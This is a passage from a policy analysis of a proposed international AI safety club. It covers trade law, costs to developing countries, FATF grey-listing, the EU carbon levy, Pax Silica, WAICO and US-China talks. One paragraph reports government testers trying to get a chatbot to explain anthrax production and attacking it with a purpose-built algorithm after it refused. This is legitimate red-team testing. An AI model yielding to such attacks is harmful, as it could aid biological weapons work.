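A club would be legally safest if it applied its safety standard to its own developers before applying it to others, and banned only models whose misuse could kill people. A broader ban would restrict trade much more and add almost nothing to safety.

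The members should also let a developer from an uncertified country file a safety case directly, which would answer the strongest objections under both the necessity test and *US–Shrimp*. A panel would be more likely to approve if any fee covered only the cost of the extra inspections, though members might want to charge more to keep pressure on governments.

GATS lets a member recognise certificates from one country and not another, provided it gives other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar arrangement or to show that their own certificates should be recognised. If Canada accepts British test reports, it should be ready to examine Indian ones. A fixed timetable, written reasons and a right of appeal would address the complaints about procedure in the shrimp case.

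For goods, the club would gain from using an international standard, because the TBT Agreement presumes that safety rules based on such a standard do not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose could write one if it were open to every WTO member. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a group's standard as international because new countries could join only by invitation. For the same reason, a small club of allies would not get the presumption for its own standard.

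An AI club's members could also ask the WTO for a waiver of its rules. In 2003 governments set up the Kimberley Process to keep diamonds that finance rebel wars off the market, and its participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. Several of them obtained a WTO waiver for this ban on trade with outsiders. WTO members can grant a waiver by a three-quarters vote but usually look for consensus, which gives any determined opponent a chance to block it. An AI club would have to win over many of the states it intended to exclude, and they would want to know how hard it would be to qualify.

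## What joining would cost developing countries

Most of the states that an AI club would need to attract do not train frontier models, so they would have few developers to regulate. But a club's rules could still affect them, because their hospitals and banks buy AI services, their factories use AI to make goods for export, and some of these states host data centres for foreign customers.

### Buyers, hosts and exporters

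Suppose a hospital in Ghana uses a cheap foreign chatbot to write up patients' notes. If Ghana joins the club and the chatbot comes from an uncertified state, the hospital has to find another supplier. If Ghana stays out, the hospital may lose access to the approved chatbots, because Trager and colleagues suggest that members could refuse to export models and chips to uncertified states.

A country with large data centres would have more to do, because Trager and colleagues propose that it license and inspect the operators. Malaysia would therefore need a capable regulator even if it never had a frontier developer. If it did not join, its data centres could not buy newer chips from members.

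Two of the club's rules could together leave some exporters with no permitted way to use AI for goods they sell to members. Under the broad version of the import ban, members would refuse shirts from Bangladesh if the factory had designed them with a model trained in an uncertified state. The factory could switch to an approved model, but members might refuse to sell it access if Bangladesh had no certificate. Members could avoid this by dropping the broad ban or by continuing to sell ordinary AI services to countries that have no frontier developers.

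Even a factory that used only approved models would have to prove that it did. If the proof costs €5,000 a year, it adds 10 per cent to the cost of €50,000 worth of annual exports but only 0.1 per cent to €5 million worth. Wang warns that under the EU's carbon levy, exporters may spend more on measuring, reporting and verifying their emissions than on the charge itself.

### What a new member would pay for

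| Cost | Country with no developers or large data centres | Country that hosts large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A short law that adopts the club's standards | The same, plus licences for data centres |
| Regulator | A small office that checks certificates | Inspectors with the power to shut a data centre down |
| Evaluators | None, if it accepts other members' tests | A few, or an arrangement with a foreign institute |
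| Secure facilities | Almost none | Protected storage for companies' confidential records |
| Reporting | A periodic report to the club | Records of chips and of large training runs |
| Suppliers given up | Uncertified chatbots and other services | The same, plus customers who refuse oversight |

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A similar institute would cost two thirds of 1 per cent of national output in an economy of £10 billion a year, about the size of Rwanda's. Rwanda would not need one to join, because it could accept tests done elsewhere. Marwala suggests that countries with little regulatory capacity align their laws with international technical standards instead of designing their own system. An office of ten people might cost a hundredth as much as Britain's institute.

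For many buyers, the larger cost would be losing cheap suppliers. Suppose a country's businesses and government spend $1 billion a year on AI services, $400 million of it with uncertified suppliers that charge half the normal price. Replacing those suppliers would cost an extra $400 million a year. In the earlier example, a state with no frontier developer faced costs of $0.5 billion a year and joined once the club controlled a fifth of what the state could lose. With the extra cost, it would join only if the club controlled more than three fifths.

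The breadth of the ban therefore matters more to such a country than the size of its regulator. If the club banned only uncertified frontier models, the country could keep the small, cheap ones it uses for bookkeeping and translation. If those made up three quarters of its uncertified spending, the extra cost would fall to $100 million, and the club would need to control only three tenths.

### What the grey list costs

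An unfavourable verdict can also be expensive in itself. FATF's grey list publicly identifies countries that have weak controls on money laundering and have agreed to fix them. Listing carries no sanctions, but foreign banks may drop customers in a listed country to save the cost of extra checks, and investors may treat the listing as a warning.

In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. They used lasso, a statistical technique that selects the relevant influences from many candidates, and found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average when FATF gray-listed a country. Because they measured the flows against quarterly GDP, a country that produces $40 billion a year would lose about $760 million in a quarter.

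Most of the earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review found smaller effects or none. One study of 38 tax havens found little systematic change. Another, based on records of payments between banks, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. A third, however, estimated that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 per cent.

The newest estimate is much lower than the IMF paper's. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for the same country. Part of the gap arises because they measured only the effect of publishing the list, not what banks had already done while FATF was still evaluating the country. The full cost of a bad assessment is therefore probably above their figure,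 though 7.6 per cent looks high beside most of the other studies. No method can fully separate the effect of the listing from that of the troubles that led FATF to list the country.

Lagarda and Verastegui also found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after FATF removed a country from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

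If a neutral assessor published scores for AI regimes, investors might react in the same way before any member denied a country anything. The reaction would probably be milder, because banks can face heavy fines for handling dirty money, whereas a company that buys software from a low-scoring country risks little unless the club's members punish it. Chip exporters and cloud companies do risk penalties, so countries that host data centres have the most to lose from a low score, and a mistaken score could hurt them for years after the assessor corrected it.

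### Mozambique and the carbon levy

Forecasts of what the EU's carbon levy would do to Mozambique have ranged from a severe loss to a gain. Mozambique's only aluminium smelter, Mozal, has accounted for about a quarter of the country's export earnings. Club of Mozambique's *Mozambique renewing contracts with megaprojects* reported an early forecast that the levy would cost €350 million a year and reduce GDP by 2.5 per cent. That forecast assumed the smelter relied on coal-fired electricity from South Africa. A World Bank index put Mozambique's exposure at 0.6 per cent of GDP, the highest of the countries it covered.

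The International Growth Centre, a research body that advises governments in poor countries, describes the power supply of Mozal, an aluminium smelter in Mozambique, as largely hydroelectric in *Why CBAM matters for Mozambique's industrial future*. Mozal's aluminium therefore carries much less carbon than Chinese or Indian aluminium. Wolfram and Pereboom (2025), in *Implications of EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism for Mozal*, ranked the world's smelters by production cost, with the cheapest at the bottom.

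| Mozal's electricity price | Cost ranking with no carbon charge | Cost ranking if every smelter paid $75 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per megawatt-hour | 39th percentile | 15th percentile |
| $60 per megawatt-hour | 69th percentile | 26th percentile |

Wolfram and Pereboom call the right-hand column an upper bound. It includes a charge for the emissions from smelters' electricity, although the levy on aluminium so far covers only emissions from the smelting itself, and it leaves out the EU's gradual phase-in.

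Nobody can check these forecasts against Mozal's sales, because the smelter stopped work in March 2026. It stopped because its owner, South32, and the government could not agree on a price for electricity, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026), and not because of the levy.

Estimates for the rest of Africa vary as widely. A 2023 study from the London School of Economics and the African Climate Foundation ran two models at the same carbon price (cited in African Business, *Africa braces for impact of EU carbon border tax*, 2025). In one, no African country lost more than 0.18 per cent of GDP. In the other, the continent lost 0.91 per cent, or $25 billion. Assous (2025), of the climate think tank Sandbag, expects importers of African goods to pay about €1.5 billion a year in charges but to recover more than half through higher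 prices in Europe. In his model, Egypt, Algeria and South Africa lose, while Mozambique, Ghana and Cameroon gain. *Economic implications of the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Chepeliev and van der Mensbrugghe, 2026) found modest effects on the South African and Mozambican economies as a whole but significant ones on particular industries.

The results depend as much on the data as on the model. Clausing and colleagues (2025) cite a version of the World Bank's index that puts Zimbabwe first instead of Mozambique. A later paper covering 176 countries and territories, presented to the Coalition of Finance Ministers for Climate Action, found that switching emissions data sources could reverse a country's result.

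IGC warns that without a credible system for measuring emissions, Mozambican companies may count as heavy polluters by default, however clean they are. An AI club could make the same mistake with poor countries if its assessors treated missing evidence as failure. A country with careful data-centre operators but no paperwork would then fare as badly as one with careless operators.

Mozambique could at least benefit from the levy by taxing carbon itself, because the EU deducts carbon prices paid at home. Wolfram and Pereboom calculate that a carbon tax of $75 a ton on Mozal would raise about $87 million a year, equal to 2 per cent of the government's 2023 tax receipts. Filing safety reports would bring a government no such revenue.

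African countries have asked the EU for money and technical help, or at least for exemptions and a longer transition. The EU had not agreed by May, according to NTU (2026), a university in Singapore.

### Who can test a frontier model

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused their various requests, they attacked it with an algorithm they had written for the purpose. To repeat this test, a country would need people who understood both AI and pathogens, access to the model, and somewhere secure to keep the answers.

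Few developing countries have all of that. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the international network of government testers. Kenya is the only African member, and none is in South Asia. India announced its own AI safety institute in 2025 but does not belong to the network. Membership is also a poor measure of skill, because it does not show that a government's staff could test a frontier model unaided.

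Training evaluators in every country is unrealistic. If each of Africa's 54 states hired ten, they would need 540 people, probably more than now do this work full time worldwide. Keeping them would also be hard. Wang notes that many developing countries struggle to retain expert teams even for their greenhouse gas reports, and AI companies pay far more than environment ministries.

### Rules written by others

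Critics of such clubs object that rich states would write rules that suit themselves and create barriers for poor states. Marwala warns that technical standards will reflect the priorities of a few actors if the bodies that write them lack broad representation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) traces the gap in AI development to unequal education, research capacity and infrastructure, which a seat on a committee would not fix. Even a neutrally worded rule can exclude countries. For example, if a club accepted evidence only from laboratories with a secure computing facility, it would exclude Nigerian auditors without access to one.

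Defenders of common rules reply that these states are also among the most exposed to harm they cannot control. A criminal could use an American or Chinese model to shut down a hospital in Malawi, which has no authority over the developer, little money for computer security and a market too small to give it leverage. A club that made developers prove their models safe would protect Malawi whether or not it joined.

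That reply supports having a club but is a weak argument for charging Malawi to belong. Malawi's own AI law would add almost nothing to its safety, because the dangerous models come from elsewhere, and existing members would gain more from its joining. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest case for including more states is that a regime has to be global to work, since bad actors can move or hide their location. If members want Malawi inside so that nobody can use it as a base, they have reason to pay most of what joining costs. They also have reason to give it a say in the standards, which the mixed board that Trager and colleagues suggest would do.

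### Inspection by an international body

Trager and colleagues accept that smaller and poorer states could not build or maintain the regulators their scheme requires, so they propose that the IAIO, their certifying body, inspect companies on behalf of any government that asks. The government would keep the power to punish but avoid the cost of setting up a technical agency, updating it whenever the standards changed and protecting companies' secrets from hackers.

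Outside inspectors might also be more believable. Trager and colleagues recall a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that people would trust a lift less if the notice inside said the building's owner had inspected it.

The IAIO would certify countries partly on the basis of its own inspectors' work, which would give it a reason to overlook their mistakes. Trager and colleagues put certification and inspection in separate parts of the organisation, but officials from member states should probably also check a sample of the inspections. Punishment is the greater problem. If inspectors found an illegal training run at a data centre in Namibia, a Namibian minister would have to close what might be the country's largest foreign investment. The government could reduce the temptation to ignore violations by making every licence suspend automatically after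 an adverse finding.

Trager and colleagues cite as a precedent the help Kyrgyzstan received after its 2016 aviation audit. According to ICAO, the auditors were concerned about how the country certified airlines and how it supervised them. Experts began work there in February 2017, and Kyrgyzstan resolved both concerns after three years of assistance. France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated training courses. The World Bank later paid British advisers to update the country's aviation safety programme, according to the British Aviation Group.

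The Kyrgyz case is good evidence that outsiders can help a small state meet a technical standard, and a realistic guide to how long that takes. It is weaker evidence for inspection as a service, because Kyrgyz officials remained responsible for inspecting their own airlines.

Kyrgyzstan's improved safety audit did not get its airlines into Europe either. The country met about 86 per cent of ICAO's requirements in 2024, up from 81 per cent in 2017, but the EU's 2006 ban on all Kyrgyz airlines remained in force, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. A poor country that spent three years satisfying the IAIO would want members to promise beforehand to accept the result.

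### More time, and exemptions

FATF has already had to decide how much to expect of poor countries. In October 2024 it changed its rules so that a country the United Nations classifies as least developed normally goes forward to the review that can lead to listing only if FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. A country that does go forward may get two years to make progress, which is longer than usual. FATF (2024) expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

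An AI club could let a country join on the day it passed the required law, then give it a year to register its data centres and another two to arrange inspections. Access should begin when the country joins, because a country that had to wait three years for it would bear the costs before getting the benefits. The risk to existing members would be small as long as the country had no large data centres. Members would need to set an end date for provisional membership, or it could become a permanent way of avoiding the rules.

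Exempting every state without a frontier developer would be simpler, but it could create the compute havens that Belfield warns about. An exemption should therefore last only until a large data centre opens in the country.

A data centre with 999 H100 chips would be just under the 1,000-chip threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. At a third of their rated speed, its chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the proposed threshold for licensing a model, in about five weeks. Ten such data centres working together could reach 10²⁵, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in the same time. A chip limit would therefore have to apply to all the advanced chips in a country rather than to each data centre. The states that sell chips could enforce it by counting what they ship.

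Exemptions should not cover running models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A criminal group could rent a small data centre to run a stolen model, so an exempt state would still need a law letting it cut off such a customer and an official other members could call.

### Who pays, and with what

Christoph would use the money from auctioning compute permits to pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. In the earlier example, two developers bought 40 permits between them at €1 million each. That €40 million would cover about half of the British institute's yearly budget, or several dozen small offices. But if the careless developer improved its safeguards until it needed only ten permits, the same number as its rival, revenue at the same price would halve. The fund would shrink as the scheme succeeded, so poor members would need a guaranteed minimum.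 Finance ministries would also have to give the money away, and the EU's response to African requests over the carbon levy is not encouraging.

Members could offer access to AI instead of cash. Scholefield and colleagues report that sharing AI resources could attract states far from the frontier, and that leading states might favour sharing because it would enlarge their companies' markets. Discounted computing or models would address the objection about cheap suppliers. Covering the whole price difference would be too expensive, since forty countries like the one in the earlier example would need $16 billion a year. A club could more plausibly guarantee access for hospitals, schools and universities.

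Members would do better to provide access to AI models as an online service than to hand over the weights. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and a government that held a model's weights could remove its safeguards. With an online service, the supplier can stop misuse, but the customer remains dependent on the supplier, as with rented computing power.

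Kenya, for example, would have reason to doubt a promise of access. The partners Belfield suggests for a shared frontier computing project are all rich allies of the United States. Washington can also reimpose the controls that shut off Anthropic's newest models in June. A guarantee would have to limit the grounds for cutting Kenya off and provide for notice and a substitute supplier.

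## Whether clubs gain members or harden rival blocs

A government that distrusts a club's promises may look for another club. Supporters of conditional access expect exclusion to pressure outsiders into adopting the rules and joining. Critics expect it to give outsiders a reason to form a second club with looser safety rules or none. The climate simulations can't settle this, because Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would neither retaliate nor form their own club, and Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allowed for retaliation but not for rival clubs.

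### When a second club becomes attractive

In an earlier example, a state with no frontier developer stood to lose $1 billion a year if every other country denied it a club's benefits, and the safety rule cost it a net $0.2 billion. Now suppose a rival club with no safety rule supplies some of the same products and chips. The table shows what each choice is worth to the state, in billions of dollars a year.

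| Who controls the supply | Joins the safety club only | Joins the rival only | Joins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety club 75 per cent, rival 15 per cent | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Safety club 50 per cent, rival 40 per cent | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The top row roughly matches the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI computing power.

If the state has to choose, it joins the safety club in the top row. In the bottom row it joins the rival, although the safety club still controls half of the supply. When the two clubs together supply 90 per cent, the state switches once the safety club's share drops below 55 per cent. It would do best to join both. A ban on double membership leaves it 0.15 worse off in the top row and makes it leave the safety club in the bottom row.

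The rival is more attractive than these figures suggest if the government fears depending on one supplier. Suppose it sees a one in ten chance each year that its main supplier will cut it off, as Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June, and that a cutoff would cost it $3 billion. A second supplier that prevented the loss would be worth $0.3 billion a year, twice the value of the rival's ordinary supplies in the top row.

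The outcome also depends heavily on whether members judge a state by its conduct or by its alliances. If they admit any state that makes developers test their models, an outsider can join by changing its law. If they admit only allies, changing its AI rules won't help an outsider, and it might as well spend its money on developing its own supply of what the club withholds.

### Three earlier clubs

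From about 1950, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Because membership followed alliances, the Soviet Union could not qualify by improving its conduct in any one field. From the late 1960s it organised its allies to build copies of IBM's System/360 computers, which worked but reached users years after the originals. The embargo drew no members from the Soviet bloc, but it and the faults of Soviet planning probably both helped to keep the bloc's supply of computers poor.

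CoCom also divided its members. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to deliver. Washington lifted the sanctions within months. The members closed CoCom in 1994, after the bloc it was meant to contain had collapsed.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, included both sides of the Cold War from the start. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, then began to agree common conditions for exports. Since 1992 the group's members have generally supplied reactors and nuclear fuel to states without recognised nuclear weapons only if those states open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The group now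 has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

Argentina and Brazil had denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built enrichment plants that were not open to international inspection. Both accepted full inspection in the 1990s and later joined the treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Supporters of clubs hope for this outcome, but the return of civilian government in both countries probably mattered more than the group's export rules.

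Pakistan took the other course. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran its enrichment programme, used stolen European designs and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A few excluded states had in effect created a second market. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group weakened its own condition by exempting India, which had never signed the treaty. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them.

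FATF has the best record of attracting outsiders. The G7 founded it in 1989, and in 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. By October 2006 it had removed them all from the list, after they changed their laws. Russia and Israel, both listed in 2000, became members in 2003 and 2018 respectively. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to FATF's standards, and no rival body has appeared.

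Russia changed its laws to satisfy FATF, but in 2014, when Western governments discussed cutting its banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network over Crimea, it began building its own network. It depended on foreign banks both times. FATF asked for better laws against money laundering, which Moscow had its own reasons to want, while avoiding sanctions would have required a change of foreign policy. Relations with the West were also far worse by 2014, so the different demands explain only part of the difference in Russia's response.

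An AI safety club would have some of FATF's strengths, because advanced chips are at least as hard to replace as access to dollars. But fewer governments fear frontier AI than want to stop money laundering.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the largest American-led grouping on AI. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven founding countries. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

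Pax Silica has grown quickly, partly because joining requires little of members. Its founding declaration isn't binding. Members share investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to coordinate export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026). The State Department announced a $250 million fund in March, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had provided or officials had spent. Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but found few tangible results by August. He notes criticism that it is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

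Countries that host an AI pact's projects can face domestic opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large demonstrations in the Philippines against a planned technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to coordinate protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure, and proposed five working groups. The declaration imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed it, so the declaration doesn't yet unite the states that control the chip supply.

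Signing did not bring easier access to chips either. Within days, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sending advanced chips to Singapore, one of the ten. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* had already described a hierarchy in which allies help build the technology while clients buy chips and services on transactional terms. Singapore's case suggests that Washington can treat even a member of the alliance like a client when it worries about smuggling.

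None of this depends on how a member regulates AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, says in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* that American-led systems must become "the global default". The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments signed at the June summit and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) interprets the statement as a choice of growth over strict regulation. The statement does not call for model testing, but MLex's reading goes a little beyond the wording, which also mentions secure and trusted AI and would not stop a signatory from passing a safety law.

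One Pax Silica project could still help a safety club. The State Department wants to fund a system, starting in Panama, that verifies shipments cryptographically and speeds trusted cargo through customs. Bean expects such tracking could help enforce chip controls. The same records could support the chain of custody that Belfield proposed.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By 19 August it had 38 members, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

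China offers development help, including 5,000 places on AI training courses that President Xi promised developing countries over five years. There is demand for this kind of help. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's July dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
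|---|---|---|
| Began | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Leader | United States | China |
| Members | 24 by June 2026 | 38 by August 2026 |
| Main offer | Joint investment and secure supply chains | Training and technical help |
| Binding safety condition for members | None | None reported |

WAICO's stated aims include making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no rules that a member must adopt. Such rules would conflict with the principle of "digital sovereignty" in China's July position paper, which says every country may choose its own path for developing AI. A body that took this principle literally could hardly refuse to admit a country for failing to test its models.

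The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature had ratified the agreement by November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal post that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing. According to the post, a ministry spokesman said China was taking the lead in ratifying it.

Two groups with dozens of members now exist, but their growth is weak evidence that a safety club would grow too. Governments have joined them for investment, training or good relations with a great power, without accepting an expensive rule in return. The climate alliances attracted members in much the same way. States that need an alternative to an American-led club could, however, build on the two groups.

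### Kazakhstan and the American letter

Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. No other country is known to have joined both. Reuters then obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged them to choose between the American and Chinese frameworks.

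The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. It remains unclear whether any government received a final version. China answered that forcing countries to choose would serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

Kazakhstan is the state in the earlier table that joins both clubs. Washington could probably make most such states choose its side while it holds three quarters of the computing power, but it would gain little because membership commits them to few obligations. The demand would also confirm the fear of dependence that leads governments to join both clubs. And a letter about loyalty would give Kazakhstan no reason to regulate its data centres, which is what a safety club would care about most.

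Many governments seem to prefer Kazakhstan's approach, even if they have not signed both agreements. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites a September CSIS report which found that many middle powers are "joining everything" in the debate over AI rules. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but CSIS is an American think tank.

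### Retaliation against regulators

A club that regulated American developers would have to expect economic pressure from the United States. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on access to American chips for any country whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies.

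This reverses conditional access, since a country would lose chips for regulating American companies rather than for lacking safety rules. Whoever controls the chips can use them to weaken safety rules as easily as to spread them, so a club that relied on American suppliers would depend on the US government's view of regulation.

The EU has resisted more than Canada did. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation, and in December American trade officials named European companies that might face restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The European Commission still took up its powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. It did postpone the duties on high-risk systems, but European companies had also lobbied for that, so it is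 hard to say how much the American threats contributed.

The inequality for when a state joins must also include the cost of retaliation. Suppose an EU-led club controls 30 per cent of what the state with no frontier developer could lose. Joining is then worth 0.3 − 0.2 = $0.1 billion a year. If Washington threatened the state with tariffs costing $0.15 billion, the state would stay out. The EU can withstand such threats because its market is large, but most of the smaller states that a club hopes to recruit cannot. Members might have to promise to compensate one another for retaliation. The EU's law against economic coercion similarly allows it to respond collectively when a single member state is pressured.

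### A coalition or an open forum

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models after independent testing. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took a similar proposal to a closed lunch with G7 leaders at Evian on 17 June. Amodei wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would cooperate on access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and risks such as bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that Washington could lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The meeting produced no binding commitments, and Washington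 had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models five days earlier.

A coalition of this kind could start quickly, because its members already trust one another and control most of the chip supply. It could also put real pressure on any developer in its territory. Its weakness as a safety club is that it judges China by geopolitical alignment. Beijing would get no chips even if it adopted every testing rule in Amodei's essay, so the coalition would give it no reason to adopt them.

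In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) criticises the essay for comparing AI to nuclear weapons while ignoring how governments dealt with those weapons. The main institutions for controlling them, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, were open to rivals as well as friends. He argues that a weapon designed with a model's help would also threaten people outside the coalition, and that inspectors need to see the places where the danger arises. States that had no part in writing the rules are also less likely to follow them. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attack playing a central role in setting standards.

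Ryan concedes that biology and software are hard to inspect. Talks on inspecting biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start early. Governments might also conclude that a universal treaty would arrive too late if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.

The nuclear record partly supports both men. A nearly universal treaty set the rules, while a group of suppliers that began with seven states controlled exports. But the suppliers included the Soviet Union, and most countries could qualify for supplies by accepting inspections. Amodei's coalition could grow in the same way if it published conditions that any state, including China, could meet. Its members would then have to accept that a rival might qualify and receive the chips.

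The forum for testing standards that Sam Altman proposed at the same lunch comes closer to what Ryan wants. China could join it without conceding anything on chips. But the forum would do little about free-riding because it would deny outsiders nothing, and a state could attend every meeting while its developers released untested models.

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and opposing exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily says American controls have sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Consistent with that, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was building its own supply, though he thought that supply was probably many years behind. The few orders suggest China has already decided that depending on American chips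 is too risky.

ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models. If it did so, countries that now rely on free Chinese models as a substitute would risk being cut off by both suppliers.

### The statement by 21 countries

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for something much closer to affirmative safety. They wanted companies to test frontier models before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI abilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*).

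The signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Norway, Finland, Australia, Singapore and the Netherlands. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. At least six of the 21 countries belong to Pax Silica, as does the EU, so joining an American supply-chain group evidently doesn't stop a government from asking for compulsory tests that Washington has declined to impose.

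These countries would be the most natural founders of a safety club. They host few leading developers, so membership would demand little of them, and the EU's market would give them some leverage over developers elsewhere. The Dutch government could in theory also use its control over ASML's machines as leverage, but that would risk a confrontation with Washington, whose own export controls cover machines that contain American technology.

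So far they have asked for rules but proposed no penalty for states that ignore them. Without a penalty, they are likely to repeat the experience of the climate alliances. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. That could bring in more of the important states, but with a lower standard.

### A pact between rivals

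The United States and China have meanwhile begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but Bessent's account does not include one. Neither government has announced a rule about testing or releasing models.

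The same week, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States tightened its chip controls just before the meeting, and disputes over them continued, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments are separating their supply chains while discussing shared dangers.

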